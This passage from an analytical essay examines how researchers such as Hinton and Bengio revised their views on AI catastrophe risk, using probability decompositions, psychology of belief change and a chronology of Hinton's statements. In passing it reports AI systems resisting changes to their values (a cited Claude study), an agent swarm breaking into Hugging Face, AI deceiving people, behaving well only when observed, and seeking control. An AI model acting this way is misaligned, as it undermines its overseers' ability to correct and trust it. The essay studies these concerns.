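Catastrophe can then happen in two ways, through bad goals from the beginning or through good goals that go wrong and stay wrong. Adding the two gives

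p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄ = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄].

In the second form, the arrival probability p₁ multiplies everything else, as P(A) does in Bengio's formula.

Growiec and Prettner then chose values that reproduce the overall estimates attributed to well-known people. They warn readers not to attribute these illustrative values to the people named, because as far as they knew, nobody had asked experts for the separate factors. The last column, added here, shows what each total would be if transformative AI were certain to arrive.

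| Name attached | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Total | Total if p₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 68% |
| Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 38% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| LeCun | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

Someone with the values in the last row would put the risk at only 1 in 5,000 even if they were certain that transformative AI was about to arrive. With the values in Hinton's row, raising p₁ from 0.1 to 0.7 raises the total from about 7 per cent to 48 per cent.

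The rows for Bengio and Amodei have almost the same total but quite different factors, so a researcher's overall figure is weak evidence about which belief changed. A rise from 5 to 20 per cent could come from a change in any of the four factors.

The period over which risk is estimated also matters. A researcher who was always sure that transformative AI would come eventually, but now expects it in 10 years instead of 60, has the same p₁ for all time and a much higher p₁ for the next 20 years. Their estimate of the risk over the next 20 years should rise sharply, but their estimate for all time need rise only to the extent that less time is left for safety research.

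### Thresholds

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher puts the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 10 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 20 per cent. If we ignore other routes to catastrophe, her estimate of the overall risk is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, she raises the chance of arrival to 90 per cent but leaves the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 20 per cent. Her estimate of the overall risk is now 18 per cent.

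She also supports a pause in AI development whenever the overall risk is above 5 per cent. She could have reached that threshold by assuming that a catastrophe would be 2,000 times as bad as a pause and that a pause has a 1 per cent chance of preventing it, in which case a pause does more good than harm when the risk is greater than 1 in 20. She applies the same threshold to her own work because she thinks that work she would like everyone to pause does no good on its present course. If her estimate of the risk rises from 2 to 18 per cent, she goes from opposing a pause to supporting one, and from being content with her research to regretting it.

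Four of her seven beliefs have now changed: those about arrival time, overall risk, policy and her own work. She revised only the first in response to evidence, and the others followed from it. If the same evidence also persuaded her that language models understand what they read, five have changed. Counting changed beliefs is therefore a poor way to identify wholesale change.

Thresholds also make a gradual change look sudden. To go from 10 to 90 per cent, the odds on human-level AI must go from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes evidence 81 times more probable if such AI is near than if it is not. No single exam result is that strong. Four separate observations would be enough if each were three times more probable on the hypothesis that AI is near, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81:

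| Observations so far | Chance of human-level AI within 20 years | Overall risk | Supports a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | no |
| 1 | 25% | 5% | no |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | yes |
| 3 | 75% | 15% | yes |
| 4 | 90% | 18% | yes |

The observations are equally strong, but her policy and her view of her own work change only after the second. Someone who knew her only through signed letters and newspaper interviews would see one sudden reversal, with no change before or after it. The coherence models also produce abrupt change as evidence accumulates, so we can't tell from the abruptness which account is right.

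The example's weak point is its shared threshold, because an estimate of risk doesn't determine which policy a researcher supports or how they feel about their own work. Growiec and Prettner observed in April 2026 that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had put the risk at about 10 to 25 per cent while their companies kept developing AI without slowing down.

### Whether the other factors stay fixed

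Coherence theorists would reply that people seldom hold the other factors fixed. In the mock libel case, students who decided against the investor also changed their minds about whether the internet resembles a newspaper, though they had learned no new facts about it. A researcher alarmed by a new estimate of the arrival time might similarly raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, given arrival, from 20 to 50 per cent. The overall risk would then be 45 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if only the belief about arrival had changed.

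Experts' opinions do seem to come in bundles. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2025 study by Field that found two polarised camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and puts the risk of doom low, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and puts the risk high. If researchers judged each question separately, more of them should hold mixed views. But Field also traced part of the disagreement to differences in experts' exposure to the main AI safety arguments. People who have read the same arguments will agree on several points, so the camps are weak evidence about how any one person's views changed.

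The factors can also change together for a good reason. Growiec and Prettner argue that alignment is hard partly because short timelines leave researchers less time to solve it. Someone who expected 50 more years of safety research and now expects 10 should think failure is more likely. Part of the belief about control therefore depends on when AI is expected to arrive, and a change in that part isn't evidence that someone's whole view changed at once.

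We could tell the two accounts apart by looking for changes in beliefs that neither follow from the new evidence nor depend on when advanced AI arrives. Growiec and Prettner discuss two good candidates, both taken from Bostrom. One is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so high intelligence alone does not make a system benevolent. The other is that systems will seek control as a means to almost any open-ended goal. Whether these claims are true does not depend on whether AI is built in 2030 or 2130, and a chatbot's fluency is hardly evidence for or against them. If a researcher came to accept both in spring 2023 without meeting a new argument for them, the piecemeal account would be hard to reconcile with that change.

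The proviso about new arguments matters because people who come to expect advanced AI sooner have a reason to read about a problem they had ignored. If a researcher first reads Bostrom's book in January and is persuaded by March, the book changed their mind about control, and their new opinion on arrival time explains only why they read it. Such a person should be able to name the arguments that persuaded them, and their opinion on control should change some time after their opinion on arrival.

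The test also works best on early statements, because some later evidence bears directly on control. For example, Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude resisted changes to its values. A researcher who became more pessimistic about control after seeing such evidence could be making another separate change of belief.

### Predictions

If the piecemeal view is right, Hinton and Bengio should each have doubted before November 2022 that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves, or at least left the question open. Hinton's 2015 remarks and Bengio's reading of Russell in 2019 provide a way to check this. Their statements from 2023 should contain a new estimate of when such machines will arrive but much the same view of control, apart from worry about lost time. Where the dates are precise enough to show an order, the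 new estimate should come before the changes in their views on policy and their feelings about their own work.

If a researcher's estimate of the chance of human-level AI within some period triples, their estimate of the risk for that period should roughly triple too, with some allowance for lost preparation time. A much larger rise would mean that another factor had also changed.

If this view is also right about researchers who stayed calm after ChatGPT led them to expect advanced AI sooner, they should have been confident all along that it could be controlled. Researchers who became alarmed should become less so if progress stalls and they push their forecasts back by decades. If their beliefs had instead changed all at once, the new beliefs would support one another, and the researchers could stay alarmed even after abandoning the forecast that first alarmed them.

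## The view that speech and feeling changed more than belief

A third view of the events of 2023 is that Hinton, Bengio and others were already somewhat worried before ChatGPT appeared. On this view, they then became freer to talk about their worry, thought about it more or felt it more strongly, but their estimates of the danger changed much less.

### A worry that was already there

Hinton and Bengio had both encountered the arguments for worrying about AI years before ChatGPT appeared. A researcher who accepted the premises of those arguments then, and kept working, could have become alarmed in 2023 without learning anything new.

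Some researchers also had reasons to keep quiet, as Hinton did while he worked at Google. An employee who speaks out only after he resigns seems to have changed his mind, even if his beliefs have not changed.

Researchers also take cues from one another about when to speak. The extinction statement was meant to reveal how widespread the worry was, which makes sense only if many worried experts had not been saying so. Ten equally worried researchers might differ in how many others must speak before they do. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other person, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first speaks, the rest follow, perhaps within weeks, and a newspaper reader could mistake this for ten changes of mind. If the first stays quiet, so do the rest. But the same burst of statements would appear if each researcher had persuaded the next, so the fact that many announcements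 came in spring 2023 does not favour either explanation.

ChatGPT also drew people's attention to the dangers of AI. Someone who had spent an hour a year thinking about them now had journalists, students and relatives asking questions every week. Bengio's later account of having looked the other way fits this, since he describes neglecting the problem rather than examining it and dismissing it.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

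This view depends on a difference between agreeing that something is true and using it to decide what to do. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction, first in the article *Belief and Acceptance* (1989). For Cohen, belief is an involuntary disposition that comes in degrees, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. *Mind and Supermind* quotes his definition of acceptance as "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p", which means using p as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept. A juror may feel sure that the defendant is guilty and still reason from the premise that he is innocent, because the judge has ruled out the evidence that convinced her.

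People also plan for events they think improbable, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. A researcher might have given AI catastrophe a 5 per cent chance in both 2021 and 2023, but ignored it when choosing projects in 2021 and planned around it in 2023. Her conduct and public statements would have changed while her estimate of the risk stayed the same.

Acceptance could also change several opinions at once. Cohen held that people who accept some premises are committed to whatever they can see follows from them, but that people do not automatically believe everything their beliefs imply. A researcher could therefore believe each premise of the argument for catastrophic risk for a decade without putting them together. When she began to reason from them, her views of policy and of her own work would both change without any new evidence.

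Moral reasons can bring about such a step. Soter argues in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that when people seem to have moral reasons to believe something the evidence does not support, the attitude involved is acceptance rather than belief. A scientist who decides she owes it to her grandchildren to take a small risk seriously has a good reason to act, but her decision does not make the risk any larger.

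### Knowing and feeling

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler described another gap, between what people believe and what they feel and do by reflex. Her example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway some 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. One visitor clung to the side with one hand and to a security guard with the other. She must have believed the walkway would hold to step onto it at all. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, says that such a visitor also has an *alief*, a more primitive mental state that links an appearance, a feeling and an impulse to act. The sight of the drop brings on fear and an urge to retreat, whatever she believes about the glass.

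On this view, the AI researchers believed there was a danger but felt safe, because the programs they worked with every day made silly mistakes and stopped when someone closed the window. They lost that feeling of safety when a program answered them in fluent prose.

Gendler's analysis is one way to check this. She argues that her subjects are not deceiving themselves, doubting or forgetting. People who deceive themselves resist the belief they are hiding from, but a frightened visitor to the Skywalk readily says that it is safe. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose calm was only a feeling would have agreed in 2019, if asked, that advanced AI might escape human control. A researcher who dismissed the idea when asked either believed something different or had a motive for avoiding that belief.

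Philosophers disagree about whether they need the term "alief". Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Beliefs and desires may also explain an AI researcher's calm well, since someone who enjoys the work and thinks a danger is 40 years off has little reason to worry.

Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, separates the judgment a person makes when considering a claim from belief, which he treats as a disposition to act and react in certain ways. If the two diverge, he says, the person is in an "in-between" state of belief. A later version of the paper includes the case of Ben, who reads an email about a closed bridge and realises at once that he must take another route, but drives towards the bridge on each of the next two days. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and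 sends his spouse to a dry cleaner's even though his new route passes it.

Ben is a good model of a researcher who read Russell in 2019, agreed with him and planned the next five years of research as before. He is also a problem for this view. If belief includes being disposed to act, a researcher who only half believed in the danger and now fully believes in it has changed a belief. The disagreement is then partly over the word "belief", and it is more useful to ask whether the researcher began giving different answers about the danger after 2022, or gave the same answers and only began acting on them differently.

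*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post by someone who works for an organisation focused on AI safety, describes a change in both feeling and belief. In 2022 the writer read a list of reasons to expect catastrophe by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The list seemed "intellectually convincing", but "it didn't feel that real", and the writer did little about it. The writer later grew sceptical of the more extreme fears and put the chance of doom at 5 to 15 per cent. The risk felt real only after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. After the incident, the writer also took much shorter timelines seriously and called loss of control the default path unless society responded. Unlike ChatGPT, the incident was direct evidence about control, so it gave the writer a reason to revise that belief.

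### Remembered opinions

Researchers' own accounts of how they changed are not conclusive, because people can misremember what they used to think. The students in the mock libel case misremembered opinions they had given half an hour earlier, and political scientists have found similar errors over periods of years.

Markus (1986), in *Stability and change in political attitudes*, used interviews in which parents and their children gave their positions on matters such as welfare spending and equality for women in 1973 and again in 1982. In 1982 they also recalled their 1973 answers. According to the summary in Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001), *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?*, the participants' views had been fairly stable, but they remembered them as more stable than they were.

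The same review cites a study by Niemi, Katz and Newman that compared Americans' party loyalty in 1972 and 1976. About 78 per cent reported the same loyalty both times, and 96 per cent of these correctly said that they had not changed. Of those who had changed, 91 per cent also said that they had not. So in a group of 100, about 22 people changed and only two of them reported it. If the 4 per cent of stable voters who answered wrongly all claimed a change, that would add three people, and three of the five who reported a change would not have changed.

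People can forget even a large, recent change in their own opinions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing schoolchildren for racial integration. A week or two later, they grouped three students who agreed about busing with a fourth who had been secretly briefed to argue the other side. Most of those who had favoured busing turned against it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions, warning them that the answers would be checked. The students who had favoured busing recalled, on average, that they had opposed it. None of the students reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

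But memory can also exaggerate change. According to Lowenthal and Loewenstein, the psychologist Michael Ross explained both errors by arguing that people seldom retrieve their old opinion. They start from what they think now and adjust it by their theory of how they have changed. Most people assume they change little, so they adjust too little. But many also believe that people grow more conservative with age, so older people recall having been more progressive in their youth than they were. In Markus's interviews, the parents thought they had changed more than their children had, though the two groups did not differ significantly.

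Researchers who think of 2023 as a conversion already believe that they changed a great deal, and this belief should lead them to remember their old opinions as further from their new ones than they were. Strong feelings may have the same effect. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* reports that, after an American presidential election, disappointed supporters of Kamala Harris remembered having been more optimistic than their recorded forecasts showed, while Donald Trump's supporters remembered having been more pessimistic. The suggested explanation is that these memories made sense of how the voters now felt. A scientist who is now frightened might likewise remember having been less worried than he was.

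The view that the worry was there all along is open to the opposite error. Loewenstein's work on emotion implies that people who are worked up about an issue remember having been more agitated about it in the past than they were. An alarmed researcher could sincerely recall years of private unease after having had only a passing thought in 2016. Reports of conversion and of long-standing worry are therefore both weak evidence unless somebody wrote the earlier opinion down.

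### What people know of their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson also give reason for caution about researchers' explanations of what changed their minds. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

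In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by mentioning things like the detergent's box or what their mothers used.

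In the study closest to the question of coherence, students watched a film of a college teacher answering questions either warmly or coldly. They then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both films. Most who saw the cold version found all three irritating. They insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, although the dislike had come first. Similarly, an AI researcher might report that the arguments about control alarmed him, when he had become alarmed first and then found the arguments more convincing than before.

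Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by picking a plausible cause, and so are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. ChatGPT was both, so a researcher who names it as the trigger may well be correct. But the researcher would probably name ChatGPT even if a colleague's remark had been a bigger influence.

These studies have limits as evidence about scientists. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. The choices were trivial and took moments, whereas Hinton and Bengio had months to think and wrote or spoke about their reasons at length. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports as a rich source of data that researchers can combine with other data.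 For the AI researchers, the other data are letters, papers, interviews and jobs that can be dated.

### The people who become cases

Hinton and Bengio are famous cases because they changed their minds and told the press. The press had less reason to cover people who had warned about AI for 20 years, who became slightly more worried each year, or who became less worried after seeing GPT-4.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort the picture. If 1,000 researchers rethink AI risk, 900 gradually and 100 suddenly, and the press reports 1% of the gradual changes and 25% of the sudden ones, it reports nine gradual changes and 25 sudden ones. Almost three quarters of the reported changes are then sudden, though only a tenth of all the changes are.

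No one has measured how often AI researchers changed their minds suddenly rather than gradually, but research on political attitudes suggests that sudden change is unusual. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites a large study in which party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades, while a minority of other attitudes shifted in small, consistent steps. The comparison is limited because party loyalty is a matter of identity, while a forecast about technology should change when the technology does.

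Because of this selection, these few cases can't show how AI researchers in general change their minds. Selection is less of a problem for working out what happened in one person's case. Whether Hinton thought in 2015 that people could control superior machines does not depend on why he later became famous, though the reason for his fame may affect which of his old remarks journalists dug up.

### Costly acts

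Defenders of a real change of belief can reply that some of these researchers did more than talk or sign a one-sentence statement. They gave up a senior post or abandoned a successful line of research at the height of their careers, and people rarely make such sacrifices for an opinion they have comfortably held for years.

Redirecting a research programme, as Bengio did when he turned to safety research, is better evidence of a change in thinking than resigning in order to speak. A resignation like Hinton's fits the view that speech changed more than belief, because it removes the obstacle to speaking. Hinton was also near the end of his career, so he gave up less by leaving. Bengio's turn is harder to explain as newfound freedom, since a tenured professor could have voiced an old worry without changing what his laboratory did.

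Even an act that requires sacrifice, such as redirecting a laboratory, shows how seriously a researcher takes an idea now, but it does not show what they thought of it before or which belief changed. Planning around a 5 per cent risk is reasonable, so a researcher might redirect a laboratory after starting to act on an old estimate, without having raised it.

### Four test questions

The three views predict different things about the dated record, and four questions show where they differ. "Before 2022" here means before ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject, and later recollections do not count as answers.

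| Test question | Wholesale change | Piecemeal change | Change in speech and feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the control belief already pessimistic before 2022? | No, or much less so | Yes, or at least undecided | Yes, and the researcher said so when asked |
| Did beliefs that the evidence did not bear on move too? | Yes, several of them | No, except those that follow from a new arrival time | No, but the researcher talks about them more often and more strongly |
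| Was the change sudden or stepwise? | Sudden, with several beliefs changing close together | Stepwise, with arrival time first and policy and own work later | Sudden in public, with little change in private estimates |
| When later evidence came, did the beliefs move together again? | Yes, or they all held firm together | No, only those the evidence bears on, and what follows from them | No, though tone and activity may rise and fall with events |

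Early pessimism about control would count against the view that researchers changed their minds all at once, but it fits both the view that they changed belief by belief and the view that mostly their speech and feelings changed. Their estimates of when human-level AI will arrive can help distinguish those two. If a researcher put it many decades away in 2018 and within 20 years in 2023, at least one belief changed, and freedom to speak cannot explain that. If the estimate barely moved while the researcher's warnings became urgent, a change in feeling or circumstances is the better explanation.

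## Geoffrey Hinton, belief by belief

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when the company bought a three-person start-up he had founded, and he stayed for ten years. Journalists interviewed him about AI long before ChatGPT, so some of his earlier opinions were quoted at the time. The most useful quotes are from 2015, when he discussed the future of AI with Nick Bostrom in front of a reporter.

### What he said in 2015

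*The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* article (Khatchadourian, 2015), reports a conversation with Hinton at the Royal Society in London, after a conference where he had given the keynote. Hinton said he did not expect AI for decades, apparently meaning the general, human-like kind that Bostrom wrote about. "No sooner than 2070," he said, and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless."

Earlier that day, a listener had objected to Bostrom that people cannot control even basic computer worms, so they might not be able to contain advanced AI. Bostrom replied that people tended either to think the problem was probably "hopeless" or to expect it to solve itself, and that both opinions gave them an excuse to do nothing. Hinton was apparently siding with those who saw no hope.

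When Bostrom asked what he meant, however, Hinton said, "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." He believed that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The remark reminded Khatchadourian of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb and said that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet".

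Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

Seven years before ChatGPT, Hinton, then 67, already doubted that people could control superior machines, and he expected governments to misuse them. He kept working anyway, and he estimated that the danger was at least 55 years away.

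These remarks come from one informal conversation and do not show what he thought for the next seven years. If he had grown calmer about control by 2021, a comparison of 2015 with 2023 would miss it. A November 2020 interview with *MIT Technology Review* covers other beliefs. Hinton said that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was "going to be able to do everything", but he thought this would take several conceptual breakthroughs and a massive increase in scale. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had 175 billion connections. Hinton described it as about a thousand times smaller than the brain and took that difference as a sign of how far the models still had to go.

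### The argument for digital superiority

In his last few years at Google, Hinton was trying to make AI hardware more like a brain. An ordinary computer stores each weight, the strength of a connection in a neural network, as a number that any other computer can read. In a brain, the strength is a physical property of the connection itself. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) describes Hinton's plan for chips that would work the same way and learn by varying their electrical conductance.

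Hinton hoped that such chips would cut the power an AI system needs from a megawatt to 30 watts. The drawback was that nobody could copy what a chip had learned, because the knowledge would depend on the quirks of that particular chip. Each new chip would "have to go to school", and its knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. Hinton called this "mortal" computing. His December 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* described a learning method that could run on such hardware, and argued that mortal computation might be the only way to run a very large network on a few watts.

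His case for digital superiority starts from what mortal chips give up. He set it out in a lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, "Two Paths to Intelligence", which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises. The argument goes like this:

1. Digital computers can carry out exactly the same computation on different machines, so engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a network.
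2. Each copy studies different data and works out how its weights should change.
3. The copies average their changes, and every copy adopts the result. Each has then learned something from all the data.
4. Brains and analogue chips cannot do this, because a connection strength that is useful in one has no fixed meaning in another.
5. They can pass on knowledge only when a learner imitates a teacher's outputs, which is slow.
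6. Digital computers can also use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which scales much better than any method found so far for analogue hardware.

Hinton concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

The averaging in step 3 is simple arithmetic. Suppose that N copies share a weight w, and that copy i finds it should change by Δwᵢ. Every copy then uses

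new w = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N) / N.

For example, suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies of a network. Training on chemistry text would raise it by 0.04 in one copy, and training on legal text would lower it by 0.02 in the other. The average change is +0.01, so the weight becomes 0.51 in both copies. Every other weight is updated the same way at the same time, and there can be a trillion of them. Averaging would be useless for two analogue chips, because a weight of 0.50 on one might have the same effect as 0.30 on the other.

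Step 5 draws on Hinton's own research. He had developed "distillation", a way for a large network to teach a smaller one through its answers. He explained it to Rothman with the example of an art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian but, unusually, looks rather like a Raphael. A student learns more from this than from the name "Titian" alone. Similarly, the large network passes on its probabilities for many possible answers as well as the right one. But distillation still conveys far less than copying the weights directly.

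Step 6 depends on precision. Backpropagation works backwards from an error in the network's output to find how much each connection contributed to it. This requires an exact description of the computation, which a digital computer always has. An analogue chip would need a method that works without one, and Hinton had been trying to find such a method.

Steps 1 to 5 of the argument show only that copies can take in more data. Intelligence also includes learning a lot from a little, and people may still be better at that. LeCun pointed out to Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Hinton told Rothman that a system can become really good at predicting the next word only if it understands what people are saying. He could therefore answer that more text should give a model better understanding as well as more facts. This answer makes his belief in digital superiority depend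 partly on his belief about understanding, so a critic who thinks models can predict well without understanding has little reason to accept that digital intelligence is superior.

The argument also does not explain why he changed his mind when he did. Engineers had trained copies of one network in parallel for about a decade, and it was already clear that people teach one another slowly. By early 2023, though, the analogue methods Hinton had worked on still could not match backpropagation, and language models had become much more capable.

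Hinton also changed his mind about what the difference in size between language models and the brain meant. Brown reports that in May 2023 he said language models have far fewer connections than people but know a thousand times as much. In 2020 he had taken the small number of connections as a reason to think the models were far behind the brain, but now he took it as a sign that they might have a better way of learning. This is the closest his case comes to the switch in perception that Kuhn described. But it also has an ordinary explanation, since the models of 2023 did far more with their connections than GPT-3 had.

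### How fast he changed his mind

Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* in spring 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. *TIME* dated the change to February 2023 and quoted him calling it a "slow eureka moment". Both descriptions fit if the change took weeks. He was still arguing for mortal computation at the end of December 2022, and by March he was warning about AI in public.

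Hinton has named two kinds of trigger for his change of mind. One was his work on analogue hardware. Comparing it with digital computing led him to conclude "regretfully", in Rothman's word, that digital might be more powerful. The other was what language models could do. Rothman reports that Hinton answered a Fox News interview request with "Fox News is an oxy moron", then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. Hinton pointed out the space before "moron" and was astonished when it added that the line compared the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin. In later interviews he also credited PaLM, a Google language model from April 2022 that could explain why a joke was funny. If he remembers correctly, he saw some of the evidence seven months before ChatGPT came out.

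Gardels, editor-in-chief of *Noema Magazine*, gives a simpler account, in which OpenAI's release of GPT-4 gave Hinton an "epiphany" that led him to leave Google. If *TIME*'s date is right, Hinton had begun to change his mind before GPT-4 came out in March, and GPT-4 only confirmed the change.

Nisbett and Wilson's studies are a reason to distrust an explanation as obvious as ChatGPT. Hinton's account is more credible because few people would guess that an unfinished project on low-power chips had helped to change his mind about AI risk. His December 2022 paper confirms that he was working on the problem at the time.

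Hinton's estimate of when general-purpose AI would arrive changed in more than one step. In March 2023 he told CBS News that until recently he had expected it in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. On 1 May the *New York Times* quoted him recalling his old estimate as 30 to 50 years "or even longer". On 3 May he wrote on Twitter that he predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

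These memories do not quite match each other or the record. In 2023, his 2015 estimate of 2070 at the earliest was still at least 47 years away, near the upper end of both ranges he remembered. The difference may be a memory error like those of Holyoak and Simon's students. He may also have shortened his estimate between 2015 and 2022 as language models improved. In either case, his estimate fell by decades.

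### Leaving Google

Hinton said he left Google because of his age and so that he could speak freely. According to Brown, he also left because his view of the relationship between human and digital intelligence had changed. He told the *Guardian* in an interview published on 5 May 2023 that he was on good terms with Google and had "no objection to what Google has done or is doing". He thought that Google could not stop developing AI while Microsoft competed with it, and he blamed this on capitalism and rivalry between countries.

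Hinton's resignation from Google is the best evidence for the view that he changed what he said more than what he believed, because it freed him to talk. But he had already made some of his most striking remarks as an employee. He had been at Google for about two years when he told Bostrom and a reporter that he was hopeless about AI, and he still worked there in March 2023, when he said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Leaving therefore helps explain why he spoke so often afterwards, but it cannot explain why he had begun to expect superior machines within 20 years.

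### Control, and the mother and the baby

Hinton's case for doubting human control barely changed between 2015 and 2024. According to Gardels's summary of his 2024 Oxford lecture, Hinton said there was little historical evidence of a lesser intelligence escaping domination by a superior one, which is almost the point he had made at the Royal Society. He concluded that people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take control, so the most urgent research question was how to ensure it never wanted to.

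By then he was also explaining why a machine might seek control, repeating to Rothman his May 2023 point that control is a useful subgoal. In the Oxford lecture he also argued that if several superintelligent systems compete, those that grab the most resources will become the smartest, so competition will favour aggressive systems. He was still making the argument about subgoals in September 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the "main concern" of AI systems is to achieve the goals people give them, not human well-being.

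Neither of these explanations appears in the 2015 conversation, so it is unclear when Hinton accepted the claim about subgoals. If he accepted it only in 2023, without a new argument for it, that would suggest that his beliefs changed all at once, because ChatGPT has little bearing on whether control is a useful subgoal. But he may have accepted it years earlier, since it was central to Bostrom's book and Hinton was discussing the subject with Bostrom in 2015.

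In October 2023 Hinton said on *60 Minutes* that he could not see a path that guaranteed safety. According to Fortune (2023), he was also not sure anyone could ever stop robots from wanting to take over. He gave numerical estimates later. On BBC radio in December 2024, he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent, up from his earlier estimate of 10 per cent. In 2025, in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he gave the same range for the chance that AI eventually takes control, which is a broader event than human extinction.

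He has also said that his own estimate would be above 50 per cent, but that he lowers it because other experts think the risk is much smaller. This explains how Growiec and Prettner could attribute a total of 48 per cent to him. It also means a change in his published figure might reflect a change in how much he trusts his colleagues' opinions rather than in his own view of the danger.

In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than they are. He said that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restraint. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only good example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

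This was the exception he had named in 2015. It was a reason for pessimism then, because a mother's instincts come from biology, which machines lack. Ten years later he was asking whether engineers could supply a substitute. The belief behind the proposal dated from 2015 or earlier, though much of the press treated the proposal as new.

One advantage of the proposal is that people would not have to outwit a superior machine. It addresses the question from his Oxford lecture of how to make sure that AI never wants to take over. Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this technically, and the analogy also has problems. Evolution favoured maternal care because a mother shares genes with her child, but an AI system has no such tie to people. Developers can test whether a system behaves kindly, but a system that acted kindly only when observed would pass the same tests. Even if the plan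 worked, people would lose much of their control, because they would be in the position of a baby, who can influence its mother but does not make the family's main decisions.

Any hope the idea gave Hinton did not calm him for long. In a CNN interview on 28 December 2025, he forecast that AI would gain the ability to replace many more jobs in 2026 (Ma, 2025). He said he was probably more worried than when he left Google, because AI had progressed faster than he expected and had become better at reasoning and at deceiving people. His worry grew for specific reasons, since faster progress could bring advanced AI sooner and deception could make it harder to control.

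### From refusing a pause to asking for a slowdown

Hinton's view of policy changed more slowly than his view of control, but it eventually changed more. He told Rothman that he declined to sign the pause letter in spring 2023 because "China's not going to stop developing it for six months". He wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but when Rothman asked what people should do about AI in general, he said he did not know. He contrasted this with climate change, where scientists can at least say what a solution would look like.

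In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, also organised this statement. The statement covers only superintelligence, and it sets no six-month limit that a rival country could ignore.

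His demands became more specific in 2026. He addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September. In an interview of 6 October, reported in Chinese in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he argued that developers of advanced AI should have to prove it is safe before release, as drug companies must do for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He thought governments might have only a year or two to prepare. Ten days later, Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reported that he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

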